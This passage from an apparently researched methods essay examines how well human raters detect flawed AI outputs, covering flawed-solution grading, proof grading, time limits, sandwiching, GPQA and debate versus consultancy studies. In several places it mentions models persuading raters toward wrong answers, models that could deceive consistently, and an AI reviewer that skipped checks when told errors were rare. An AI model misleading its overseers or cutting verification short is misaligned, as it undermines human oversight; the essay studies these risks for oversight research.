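But many errors in a solution are harmless. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 solutions that had a right answer and at least one reasoning error. In eight, the model corrected the error or made it while exploring an approach. In seven, the error concerned a side remark, and in another seven it was a slip in calculation that didn't affect the conclusion. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. The sample is too small to show how common each kind of error is, but it shows that "contains an error" and "fails to support its answer" are different labels. An experimenter has to choose one and tell the raters which.

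### How well people grade flawed solutions

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice bad reasoning when the final answer is right. They took sound solutions and introduced flaws without changing the final answer. They removed a necessary fact from the problem, deleted a step, shuffled the steps, or replaced the argument with a circular one.

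The participants were 195 people in the United States, recruited through the research platform Prolific, who all had at least a secondary or high school education. Each person solved three problems based on GSM8K and graded nine solutions to other problems, three of each kind in the table below. Half the participants solved first and half graded first. They could use calculators but not AI, and earned a small bonus for each correct response.

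After seeing six graded examples, participants graded solutions from 0 to 3. Sun and colleagues counted a grade as correct if a flawless solution got a 3 or a flawed one got less than 3.

| Task | Correct responses |
|---|---|
| Solving a problem | 80.8% |
| Grading sound reasoning with a right answer | 83.1% |
| Grading flawed reasoning with a wrong answer | 80.3% |
| Grading flawed reasoning with a right answer | 74.5% |

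People were therefore about 6 percentage points worse at grading the flawed solutions with right answers than at solving such problems. They accepted 25.5% of these solutions as flawless, compared with 19.7% of the solutions with wrong answers, so a right answer seemed to make them somewhat less critical. They correctly rejected the other 74.5% of the right-answer solutions, but an experimenter who used a final-answer key would count all those rejections as mistakes, because the key doesn't match the raters' task.

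Some of the flaws are debatable. In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution gives 40 miles as the distance left after the first stop, then gives 25 miles as the distance between the stops, without showing the subtraction of 15. The grading rules count the missing step as a flaw, but many readers would fill it in without objecting. Participants did little better than chance on solutions with missing steps, which may be partly because they applied a more lenient standard rather than because they were careless.

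Most of the language models that Sun and colleagues tested were worse than people at recognizing flawed solutions with right answers, although all of the models solved at least 94.7% of the problems. GPT-5 recognized 51.6% of these flawed solutions, and OpenAI's older o1 recognized only 25.2%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, recognized 83.4%, more than people did. The comparison with people is inexact because the models also graded solutions to harder problems from MATH, while the human participants did not.

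In a further test, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and added 1 to each final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. This reversed between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts, depending on the model. The models had evidently accepted many of these solutions because the final answer was right.

### Expert grades for proofs

Many proof problems have no final answer to compare, so the key has to cover the argument. Experts usually grade it. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) calls expert grading the gold standard and relies on it for its main results, even though the researchers also built an automatic grader. Expert grading is slow and expensive, and experts don't always agree.

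Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, measured how much graders disagreed on 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They inserted errors into correct proofs, meant to lower the score by a specific number of points on a scale from 0 to 7. Two graders gave the same score 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time.

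A one-point difference matters when an experimenter needs a verdict of correct or incorrect. Mahdavi and colleagues, for example, counted grades of 6 or 7 on the same scale as correct. If one expert gave a proof 6 and another gave it 5, its gold label would depend on whose grade was used.

Human graders don't always agree, even without a fine scale. Mahdavi and colleagues cite an estimate that human labels were right 90.4% of the time in one large collection of proofs labeled correct or incorrect. In *GTBench* (2026), two experts who graded answers in graduate-level graph theory agreed only moderately (0.52 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement).

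Part of the disagreement comes from graders' mistakes. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) found that when graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants graded the same student proofs differently, one of them had often missed an error. A second grader can catch these mistakes if the two discuss their differences instead of averaging their scores.

Graders also disagree about how much a proof may leave out. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which uses grades from PhD-level experts, includes a set of grading rules that let a proof skip a step if a specialist would find it trivial. The same gap might lose a student points in an introductory course. If raters and experts apply different standards, the experiment will count the difference as rater error.

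The choice of proofs can also reveal which ones are correct. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a simple rule for guessing the labels in the collection mentioned above. It labeled a proof correct only if the text contained a row of three dashes and the problem did not contain the word "triangle". The rule was right 65% of the time, because models often failed at geometry and the models that produced more correct proofs tended to separate sections with dashes. Human raters who saw enough examples could learn the same cues without checking any math. Including both correct and incorrect proofs from every model and for every problem would make these cues much less useful.

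### What a machine-checked proof certifies

A proof assistant, such as Lean, removes much of this uncertainty. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks that each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results. A proof with a circular argument or a missing step fails, even if it sounds plausible and its conclusion is true.

But the checker can't verify that the formal theorem means what its author intended. Suppose the goal is to prove that there are infinitely many primes. The first statement below means that for every number n there is a prime p larger than n, which is what the author wants. The second differs by one symbol and means only that some number has a prime larger than it.

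```
∀ n, ∃ p, n < p ∧ Prime p
∃ n, ∃ p, n < p ∧ Prime p
```

Pointing out that 3 is prime and larger than 2 is enough to prove the second statement. Lean would accept that proof, and a careless experimenter could record it as a proof that there are infinitely many primes. A person who understands the mathematics and the formal language therefore has to compare the formal statement, including its definitions and assumptions, with the original problem. This is usually much less work than checking a long proof, but it still depends on human judgment.

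Tests of human raters also need to compare the original proof with its Lean translation, because raters usually read the proof in ordinary language. The translator may repair a gap along the way, and the checker would then certify an argument that the raters never saw. A sound proof can also fail the check because it was translated poorly.

Passing the check is therefore better evidence that a proof is right than failing it is that the proof is wrong. To measure a false positive rate, an experimenter also needs proofs that are definitely wrong. As with programs, the experimenter can insert errors, as Ospanov and colleagues did with their reference solutions, or collect a model's failures. With collected failures, an expert has to find the invalid step in each proof.

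## How much time should raters get?

An experimenter may set a time limit to match the time pressure of ordinary rating work, or to simulate a harder task by giving raters too little time to reliably check work they could check more slowly. These purposes call for different limits, and under any limit that is short enough, raters will make errors whatever the model has written.

### Haste and difficulty

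Haste matters because some ratings used in training come from people who check only briefly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists limited time, attention and care among the causes of mistakes in human feedback. A rater without time to use all the relevant information is in effect working with only part of it. Wen and colleagues cite Chatbot Arena, whose untrained, anonymous users may spend about a minute on a judgment. To reproduce such conditions, an experimenter should measure how long real raters take on similar work and set the limit to match. A longer limit would probably make raters look more reliable than they are in practice.

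A time limit used to make a task harder should be too short for raters to solve the task alone but long enough for them to use whatever help the experiment provides. It doesn't have to match how anyone normally works. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes an experiment in which people answered QuALITY questions with help from a chatbot. The instructions told participants that five minutes would usually be too short to read the story, that this was intentional, and that they would have to ask the chatbot.

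Limiting raters' time imperfectly simulates a lack of expertise, because someone who can't follow a proof may not understand it any better after another hour.

Raters in the main RLHF study had a three-minute limit, but the people whose verdicts Wen and colleagues used to train the task-specific reward model had no time limit. The study's raters therefore worked under more pressure than the people who produced its training data.

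### How a limit creates errors

In a hypothetical example, raters who finish checking always spot a wrong answer, and raters who run out of time guess, accepting half of the wrong answers. If 60% run out of time, the false positive rate is 30%, even though none of the answers was convincing. If training then makes the answers longer, so that 80% run out of time, the rate rises to 40%. An experimenter could easily conclude, wrongly, that training had made the answers more persuasive.

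Something like this may have affected the math experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, who told raters to guess if their 45 seconds ran out. The model's solutions grew longer as it trained for correctness alone, so raters had more to read in the same time. The drop in accuracy still shows that the solutions became harder to check quickly, but not how well raters would have done with five minutes.

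The effect of running out of time also depends on how the experimenter counts unfinished checks. Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as a rejection, which lowers the false positive rate when raters choose "unsure" because they ran out of time.

### How much of a story fits into three minutes

The 5,000 or so tokens of an average QuALITY passage come to roughly 3,750 words, at the usual conversion of three words to four tokens. Assume that a rater reads 240 words a minute:

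time for the whole passage = 3,750 / 240 ≈ 15.6 minutes

share read in three minutes = (3 × 240) / 3,750 ≈ 19%

A rater with three minutes can therefore read about a fifth of the story, or about 15% if they also spend nearly 40 seconds reading a 150-word argument from the model. Parrish and colleagues put the length of most passages at about 5,000 words rather than tokens. At that length, three minutes would cover only 14% even without an argument.

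Raters can learn more than this calculation suggests, because they can skim, search for a name or look up a quotation. Those methods work best when the answer is in one place. They are much less useful for showing that something never happens in the story, which a rater may need to do to reject an invented claim.

### Limits in use

Researchers have chosen very different limits, even for questions from the same collection.

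| Study and task | Limit | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues: skimming for an answer | 40 seconds, plus 5 to choose | To find questions that skimming can't answer |
| Kirchner and colleagues: grade-school math solutions | 45 seconds | To test whether solutions can be checked quickly |
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn debate: QuALITY | 90 seconds | To stop judges from simply reading the passage for the answer |
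| Wen and colleagues: QuALITY | 3 minutes | To follow earlier studies |
| Zhu and colleagues: competition math | 3 minutes, with a cutoff at 4 | None given |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn debate: QuALITY | 5 minutes | To leave enough time for the arguments and extracts |
| *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*: QuALITY with a chatbot | 5 minutes | To make participants rely on the chatbot |
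| Wen and colleagues: programs | 10 minutes | To follow an earlier study of debugging |
| Pang and colleagues: readers who checked the QuALITY labels | None | To confirm that each question has one correct answer |

The precedent for three minutes is loose. Wen and colleagues cite the two-turn debate study, which allowed five minutes per judgment.

That five-minute limit has the clearest basis of any in the table. In a pilot, Parrish and colleagues let judges read the arguments without a time limit and then gave them up to five minutes with the passage. Among the better-performing half of the judges, three-quarters finished with the first arguments within 101 seconds and with the passage within 195 seconds. Parrish and colleagues added these times and rounded the total, 296 seconds, to five minutes. A limit set this way gives most judges enough time to use the material but far too little to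 read the whole story.

### When raters stop before the limit

The same time limit can be tight for one task and loose for another. Readers in the RLHF experiment used their full three minutes. Students in the math study by Zhu and colleagues completed 17 items in an average of 27.2 minutes, or about 96 seconds per item, including time spent rating their confidence. Most of them probably felt little pressure from a three-minute limit.

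Parrish and colleagues varied the time limit in the pilot for their single-turn study, giving judges 60, 90 or 120 seconds in different rounds. Accuracy hardly changed, and it was slightly lower at 120 seconds than at 90. The researchers suggest that even 120 seconds may have been so short that judges rushed as much as they did with 60. Practice between rounds could also have hidden a small effect.

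Many judges may not have used the extra time, and a longer limit can't help those who already finish early. In the main study, which had a 90-second limit, the median worker finished in 54 to 69 seconds, depending on the material shown.

The payment scheme gave workers a reason to answer before time ran out. They earned $0.15 per question and another $0.40 if they were right. A worker who was right 65% of the time would earn $16.40 an hour at 90 seconds per question and $24.60 at 60 seconds. Even if using the full 90 seconds raised accuracy to 75%, the worker would earn only $18.00 an hour.

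The pilot is therefore weak evidence that time doesn't matter. It tested only a narrow range of limits, and even the longest gave a rater reading 240 words a minute enough time for only about 13% of a typical passage. Kirchner and colleagues also used two limits, one minute in their pilot and 45 seconds in the main experiment, but the raters and the sets of solutions differed too much for a comparison.

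### Minimum times and records of effort

Some experimenters also try to stop people from answering too fast. In the detective-story debates, Liu and colleagues made participants stay on each speech for a minimum time before opening the next. They excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words a minute or failed a question about the story, which removed 31 of 400 people. Even at 400 words a minute, a rater could read only about a third of a QuALITY passage in three minutes.

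Kaufman and colleagues discarded the 18 of 737 answers that took less than 20 seconds; the average was 133.5 seconds. Zhu and colleagues warned students not to answer too quickly and could reduce their pay if they did.

A minimum viewing time can't make raters read, since they can look away until the button appears. Whether to exclude fast answers depends on the purpose of the experiment. If the goal is to measure what attentive people can detect, careless answers are noise. If the goal is to reproduce ordinary rating work, where some people click through, excluding those answers makes the raters look too reliable. Reporting the error rate with and without the exclusions would serve both purposes.

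Time records measure how long a page was open, which is only a rough guide to how well someone checked it. Parrish and colleagues found no correlation between workers' average time and their accuracy, but workers who reported reading the extracts were more accurate than those who didn't. In Kaufman and colleagues' study of assertions, participants took about 94 seconds without an explanation and 115 seconds with an exact one, but were not significantly more accurate with the explanation. They may have spent the extra time comparing the explanation with the code.

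Records of what raters did are more informative. The number and variety of tests that programmers wrote for Wen and colleagues show whether they tried new cases or repeated the same one. Their times are harder to interpret because the programmers used at least nine of their ten minutes on average. Some would probably have kept working if they had more time, so the small difference in time between the two models may understate how much more work it took to check the trained model's programs.

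### Fatigue and practice

Raters can become careless by the end of a session even if they have enough time for each item. Kaufman and colleagues varied the number of items in a small pilot and found that participants began to lose attention after ten. They therefore gave each person ten items, in a survey that took 45 to 60 minutes.

Items differ greatly in length and difficulty, so ten is not a general limit. Kirchner and colleagues collected an average of more than 200 verdicts per rater on short math solutions, and capped each person's work at four hours to limit fatigue and learning.

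Practice can hide the effects of fatigue. Workers in the single-turn debate study were about 4 percentage points more accurate in their last ten tasks than in their first ten. If raters saw all of one model's outputs before the other's, practice or fatigue could look like a difference between the models. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by alternating answers with and without explanations throughout each session. Random order would also work. Recording each item's position would let the experimenter check whether errors increased toward the end.

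### Measuring detection against time

A single time limit gives a single false positive rate, which can't show whether errors are slow to find or beyond the rater's ability. A simple model makes the difference clear. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a formula from the theory of search, in which κ is the average time needed to find an error that is present:

chance of finding the error within t minutes = 1 − e^(−t/κ)

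The formula assumes a steady search with no growing sense of where the error is. It also implies that enough time will reveal any error. To allow for errors that raters would never recognize, let u be the share of wrong outputs that they would accept however long they looked. If raters accept everything in which they find no error, then

false positive rate = u + (1 − u) × e^(−t/κ)

The table applies this to two invented sets of wrong answers. In the first, raters can find every error, but each takes five minutes on average. In the second, half of the errors are impossible for raters to find, and the rest take 1.3 minutes each on average.

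| Time spent checking | False positive rate, all errors findable | False positive rate, half never found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 82% | 73% |
| 3 minutes | 55% | 55% |
| 10 minutes | 14% | 50% |
| 30 minutes | under 1% | 50% |

An experiment with a three-minute limit would give the same result for both sets, even though giving raters more time would solve nearly all of the problem in one set and almost none of it in the other.

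A cleaner design would therefore have people judge the same outputs under several time limits, such as one, three and ten minutes, and with no limit. Each rater would see an output only once, and the experimenter would assign the limits at random. The experimenter could then plot how often raters catch wrong outputs at each limit. A second curve would need to show how often they reject right outputs, because raters with more time might also reject more of those.

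Comparing the curves before and after training would help explain what training did. If more raters miss the trained model's errors at three minutes but not without a time limit, training has made the errors slower to find. If the gap remains without a limit, the errors mislead even people who have time to check. For QuALITY, careful readers without a time limit usually agree with the gold label, so raters might avoid many of their three-minute mistakes if they had more time. But those readers had not seen a model's argument for the wrong answer, and only new verdicts could show whether it would still mislead them.

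The main obstacle is the number of verdicts needed. Reliably distinguishing a false positive rate of 50% from one of 40% takes roughly 390 independent verdicts on wrong outputs in each condition. Testing four time limits on two models would take about 3,100, plus verdicts on right outputs. Using the same outputs under every limit reduces the number somewhat, because differences in difficulty between outputs then matter less.

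Removing the limit also doesn't guarantee a thorough check, since raters decide for themselves when to stop. In Lijo's model, a sensible checker weighs the time spent against the cost of missing an error:

best checking time = κ × ln(q / q₀), where q₀ = κ / (c − R)

Here q is the share of outputs that are wrong, c is the number of minutes a missed error wastes later, and R is the number of minutes needed to fix an error the checker finds. Checking isn't worthwhile if q is below q₀. With κ at 5 minutes, c at 600 and R at 10, the best checking time is about 20 minutes when half of the outputs are wrong, 12 minutes when a tenth are wrong, and less than one minute when 1% are wrong. Raters who know that half of the outputs in an experiment are wrong may therefore check more carefully than they would in ordinary work with a reliable model.

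Lijo tested the effect of expectations on an AI reviewer rather than on people. The reviewer checked short business briefs against company filings. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. An experiment with human raters should therefore give them the same information about the error rate under every time limit.

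## How hard should the tasks be, and what do raters already know?

Extra time helps raters only if they know enough to recognize an error. In a chemistry problem, a chemist may easily spot a wrong step that other raters would miss, so a task's difficulty depends on who is rating it.

### Too easy and too hard

When a task is too easy for the raters, they reject nearly every wrong answer. The false positive rate is then close to zero for any model, and the experiment can't detect that one model's errors are more convincing than another's. When a task is too hard, raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones and accept both equally often. If they accept a share a of everything, the true and false positive rates both equal a, and

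approval = p × a + (1 − p) × a = a

When raters can't judge an answer, their approval depends only on how willing they are to trust it, not on whether it is correct. A false positive rate of 70% on such tasks doesn't mean the wrong answers were especially convincing, because raters accepted 70% of the right ones too.

Average accuracy doesn't show how difficulty varies between questions. Raters who score 75% on two-option questions might be fairly good at all of them, or they might all know the same half and guess on the rest. In the second case, none of the questions has a useful level of difficulty. A model's argument can hardly change verdicts on the questions everyone knows, and verdicts on the rest show only how readily raters go along with the model. A pilot that collects several unaided verdicts on each question would show which case applies.

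### Sandwiching

The model should also know things that the raters don't, or we learn little from watching them judge it. The "sandwich" arrangement, which puts the model between weaker raters and stronger experts, comes from Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021).

In Cotra's proposal, researchers first train a model with demonstrations and feedback from experts. They then try to match the result using only people who lack that expertise. For example, people who can't program would train a model to solve coding puzzles, or people who speak only English would train one to translate into French with the help of a dictionary. The non-experts could ask other models to explain technical terms, or split a problem among many people. In the comments on the essay, Cotra agreed with a reader that the second round of training should use no data from the experts, because a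 method that relied on it might fail on tasks that no expert can do.

A test of raters against a hidden key has the same three levels but is less ambitious. The raters judge finished outputs instead of training a model, and the answer key replaces the experts. Another reader of Cotra's essay pointed out that an easy way to create the bottom level is to take people who could do the task and give them too little time or withhold some relevant facts. Wen and colleagues' three-minute limit and the debates about a hidden story both work this way. The alternative is to find questions that competent people can't answer even with plenty of time and access to the web.

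### Experts and non-experts on GPQA

Rein, Hou and colleagues built such a collection, GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), in 2023. Specialists wrote its 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the original results. People who had or were working toward a PhD in the relevant field were right 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting problems they later identified. Highly skilled people from outside the field were right 34% of the time, although they spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and could search the web freely.

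Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the gap in knowledge is wider than the raw scores suggest. If people either know an answer or guess at random, then

share known = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

By this estimate, the outsiders could work out about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%. Half an hour of searching did little to make up for the years of training the outsiders lacked. GPQA is therefore a better test of what happens when raters lack expertise than a task that hides a story from them.

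When GPQA appeared, GPT-4 scored 39%, slightly above the outsiders and far below the experts, so it fell between the two groups, as sandwiching requires. Current models score too high for this. The highest score on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard for the 198 hardest questions, was 95.45% in September 2026, and the site has stopped testing new models on them because scores have little room left to rise. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%.

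These scores aren't directly comparable with the experts' 65%, which comes from the full collection. A question entered the Diamond set only if the experts who checked it had answered it correctly and at most one of three outsiders had. A new group of experts would therefore probably do better on Diamond questions than on the rest, and a new group of outsiders would probably do worse.

The answer key can still grade a model that outperforms the experts, but such a model makes few errors for raters to catch. A model that scores 96.3% gets about seven of the 198 questions wrong, which is far too few to estimate a false positive rate, and some of those seven may be errors in the key. An experimenter who wants to test raters with GPQA now would have to collect many attempts at each question, use a weaker model, or instruct the model to defend wrong answers.

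### People who did better with a model's help

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, by Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, reports an early trial of sandwiching. "Scalable oversight" means supervising AI systems that know or can do more than their supervisors. The trial used the five-minute QuALITY questions and MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions from high-school to professional level. Participants knew that the chatbot, an Anthropic model, made mistakes, and they couldn't look anything up elsewhere.

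The table shows the share of questions answered correctly.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for experts or careful readers | 90.0% | 93.5% |

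People using the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model's best result and 18 to 28 points higher than they did alone. Their notes describe sensible ways of questioning it. On MMLU, they learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each option in a separate conversation so that earlier answers couldn't influence the next one. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and looked them up in the story.

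The experiment had only five people on each task, and Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each group. Without help, one had scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY, well above the model. The sandwiching design needs participants who do worse than the model on their own, but the researchers acknowledge that dropping these two made it harder to see cases where help is useless. They also showed participants the right answer after each question, which seems to have taught them little, since accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves.

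Confidence rose along with accuracy, but was sometimes too high. On MMLU, average confidence rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it. When the four people's combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 19% of the answers were still wrong.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Confirmation bias* that these participants could have made some of their gain without learning to catch the model's errors. They could have followed a much simpler policy of answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the model told them.

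An invented example with 100 two-option questions shows why this works. The rater knows the answers to 40 and would have to guess on the other 60. The model answers 75% of each group correctly.

| Number right | 40 questions the rater knows | 60 questions the rater doesn't know | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater alone | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Model alone | 30 | 45 | 75 |
| Rater answers the first group and defers on the second | 40 | 45 | 85 |

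The pair scored 85%, higher than either alone, although the rater never examined the model's reasoning. On the 60 unfamiliar questions, the model made 15 errors and the rater accepted all of them. If the rater had judged all 100 of the model's answers, they would have accepted 15 of its 25 wrong answers, a false positive rate of 60%. The ten they rejected would all have been on questions they could already answer.

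This policy also stops helping as models improve. Suppose a better model gets all 40 of the familiar questions right and still makes 15 errors on the others. The model alone and the pair now both score 85%. The pair's earlier advantage came entirely from the model's errors on questions the rater already knew, and a model will make fewer of those errors as it learns more facts.

The same arithmetic comes close to Bowman and colleagues' results. After correcting for guesses, participants knew about 43% of the MMLU answers on their own. If they had answered those and deferred to the model on the rest, they would have scored about 76% with the model's direct answers, or 80% with its best ones. They actually scored 75.4%. On QuALITY, the same policy would give between 72% and 77%, and they scored 76.8%. These estimates assume that people always recognize when they know an answer, and that the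 model does equally well on questions they know and questions they don't. The second assumption probably makes the estimates too high, because questions that are hard for people are often hard for models too. The policy could explain the scores, but other explanations remain possible.

Recchia and colleagues looked for traces of the policy in the original conversations. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one. A second dataset from the same researchers showed a wider gap, 3.6 against 5.8. If careful questioning were the main source of the gains, one might expect longer conversations to end in more right answers. But people also ask more about questions they find hard, and would get more of those wrong even if every message helped. QuALITY, where participants could check the model's output against the story, showed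 no such pattern. The case for the simple policy is therefore stronger for MMLU than for QuALITY.

### Judging a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments in which prior knowledge would help little. The two-option questions came from contract law, evidence law, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language that hardly anyone speaks. In both experiments, the researchers told participants that the model was right most of the time, and it answered exactly three-quarters of the questions correctly when asked directly.

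In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. They gave a probability for each option, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and then gave their probabilities again. Half also read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's direct answer. They fell short because doubting the model lost them more correct answers than it gained. Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong, and they answered 72 of these correctly. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also answered incorrectly in about 100 of the 576 cases where the model was right.

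Even the 72 successes overstate how well people detected errors. In 20 of them, the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In another 12, the participant had entered the wrong choice by mistake, already knew or looked up the answer, or had learned nothing useful. That leaves 40 cases, about a fifth of the model's errors, in which someone noticed a contradiction in the model's responses or pieced together the right answer from them. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving.

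Reading arguments for both options didn't significantly change overall accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without. It did make people more accurate when the model was wrong, but this result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs confirming.

The second experiment gave people much better conditions. The participants were 106 freelancers who had done similar work before, and each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For every question, they gave a first opinion, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second opinion. Then they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using other AI tools, and gave a final opinion. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help check its answer.

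Final accuracy was 74% without the list and 73% with it, again no better than accepting the model's answers. The list may have failed because its suggestions were poor. Experts thought only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

More worryingly, doing research made participants more confident in the model's answer on average, even when that answer was wrong. This happened even in a later group that could earn an extra $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence that fits what one already believes. A participant who confirms two true details in a wrong answer may then trust its conclusion.

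That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't fully separate it from a simpler one. The model may have gone wrong on questions where the easily found web pages would have misled anyone. The experiment could have distinguished the two by showing some people the opposite answer before they researched the same question.

A small comparison group suggests that the model's answers changed how people worked. Ten people who did the research without seeing AI answers averaged 73%, the same as the 106 who saw the model's answers. But the ten people's scores varied about two or three times as much, and the best two, 90% and 88%, were higher than any score in the larger group. Anyone who copied the model would have scored 75%, and the larger group's scores clustered near that figure. Ten people are too few to establish that seeing an answer holds back good researchers, but the possibility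 deserves a larger test.

### Why the model's accuracy changes the test

In most consultancy experiments, the researchers assign the model an answer to defend, and that answer is wrong half the time. A judge who trusts the model blindly is therefore right 50% of the time, and any higher score looks like a success. In real use, a model chooses its own answer and is often right. A judge who trusts it blindly is then right as often as the model is, so checking its answers is worth the effort only if it makes the judge more accurate than that.

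The difference can be large even if the rater's skill stays the same. Suppose a rater accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones.

| Share of the model's answers that are right | Accuracy of the rater's verdicts | Accuracy of accepting everything |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 78% | 90% |

In the first row, following the rater's verdicts is 20 points better than accepting every answer. In the second, following the same rater's verdicts is no better, and in the third, it would be worse.

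In practice, the two rates would also change. People who hear that a model is usually right have more reason to accept its answers, including its wrong ones, than people who hear that it is wrong half the time. The errors also differ. A model that has to defend an assigned wrong answer may do it badly, especially if its training rewarded truthfulness, while its own mistakes are answers it would give without being assigned them.

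Experiments with assigned sides are still useful because they provide as many wrong answers as right ones, which makes them efficient for measuring the false positive rate. But they reveal little about how people treat a system they have learned to rely on. Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published test with human judges in which an oversight method beat consulting a modern model that picks its own answer. They added that a model's answer can influence raters who haven't seen it, since people who believe a model is competent can often guess its answer.

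### What people believed before the debate

Raters also have opinions about the subject, and Carro and colleagues designed their study of debate around those opinions. The study included 507 people in five experiments on ten topics. Before reading anything, participants chose between two opposing statements about the general topic, then between two statements on a more specific point, with a confidence rating from 0 to 100.

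For the topic of supersonic aircraft, the general question was whether anyone had built a reliable one. The specific question was whether the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or only funded research and then gave up on it. Someone who wrongly thinks such aircraft never existed will probably choose the second answer, which is false. Across the experiments, participants' specific choices matched their general beliefs about 67% of the time.

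Carro and colleagues kept correct and mistaken general beliefs about equally common by randomly removing some responses where the groups were uneven. An even split leaves enough people who could be corrected, and enough who could be misled, for an experiment to detect movement in either direction.

The main comparison involved 92 people who each read one debate and 80 who each questioned a single consultant.

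| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 of 54 people | 16 of 39 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 of 38 people | 18 of 41 people |
| Average confidence, before → after | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

Debate's final score of 57.6% was about 9 percentage points higher than the consultant's, but with groups this small, the gap could easily be due to chance. The score also isn't clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. The beliefs recorded beforehand make the result much clearer. Debate changed the minds of about a third of the people who were wrong and only a tenth of those who were right. Answering at random would have changed about half the answers in each group. The consultant changed the minds of about two-fifths of both groups, so it was persuasive whether or not it was helping.

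The earlier beliefs also show that the people assigned to consultancy happened to know more at the start than those assigned to debate. Comparing only the final scores would therefore have understated the effect of debate.

Most of the improvement came from people with the wrong general belief, whose accuracy on the specific question rose from 20% to 44%, still worse than a coin toss. People with the correct general belief went from 62% to 70%. Debate therefore weakened the effect of a mistaken belief without removing it.

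Consultancy raised confidence more than debate did, even though it didn't make people more accurate. After a debate, though, confidence gave some indication of accuracy. Carro and colleagues combined the debate readers with participants who had read debates before a group discussion. In this combined group, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more.

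Combining several people's verdicts improved accuracy a little more. When the researchers sorted participants who had read the same debate into groups of three, a majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence was right 65.3% of the time. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% in those groups before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

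The researchers wrote the statements themselves from reliable sources, but no specialists checked them, so a few gold labels could be wrong. A wrong label would count against people both before and after the debate, so such errors are unlikely to explain why there were 19 changes in one direction and 4 in the other.

### Asking raters before showing them the output

All of these experiments suggest that, before showing an output, the experimenter should ask raters what they think the answer is and how sure they are. It would also help to ask how often they expect the model to be right.

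The experimenter can then calculate the false positive rate separately for raters who already knew the answer and those who didn't. In the invented 100-question example, the overall rate of 60% combined 0% on familiar questions with 100% on unfamiliar ones. Another group of raters might accept 60% of wrong answers on familiar and unfamiliar questions alike. Unlike the first group, these raters can detect some errors without prior knowledge. If developers mainly want to know how people will judge work beyond their expertise, the rate on unfamiliar questions is the one to report.

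A rater's prior belief is hard to collect for some outputs. A rater can name an answer to a multiple-choice question in advance, but can't have an opinion about a 50-line program they haven't seen. For a program, the experimenter could instead ask whether the rater knows how to solve the problem, or give a short test on similar problems. Testing raters in advance is also a fairer way to exclude those who know too much than removing them after seeing their results.

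Asking raters for their opinion before they see the output may change how they judge it. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people working with an AI system did worse when they saw its answer before trying the problem themselves. Raters who have to commit to an opinion may therefore check the output more critically than they would in ordinary work, or cling to their first answer. An experimenter can measure this effect by asking only a random half of the raters beforehand. A separate group that never sees the outputs can also be used to estimate what people know, but it provides only an average, and Carro and colleagues' result depended on knowing which individuals had changed their minds.

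## How should rater errors be counted?

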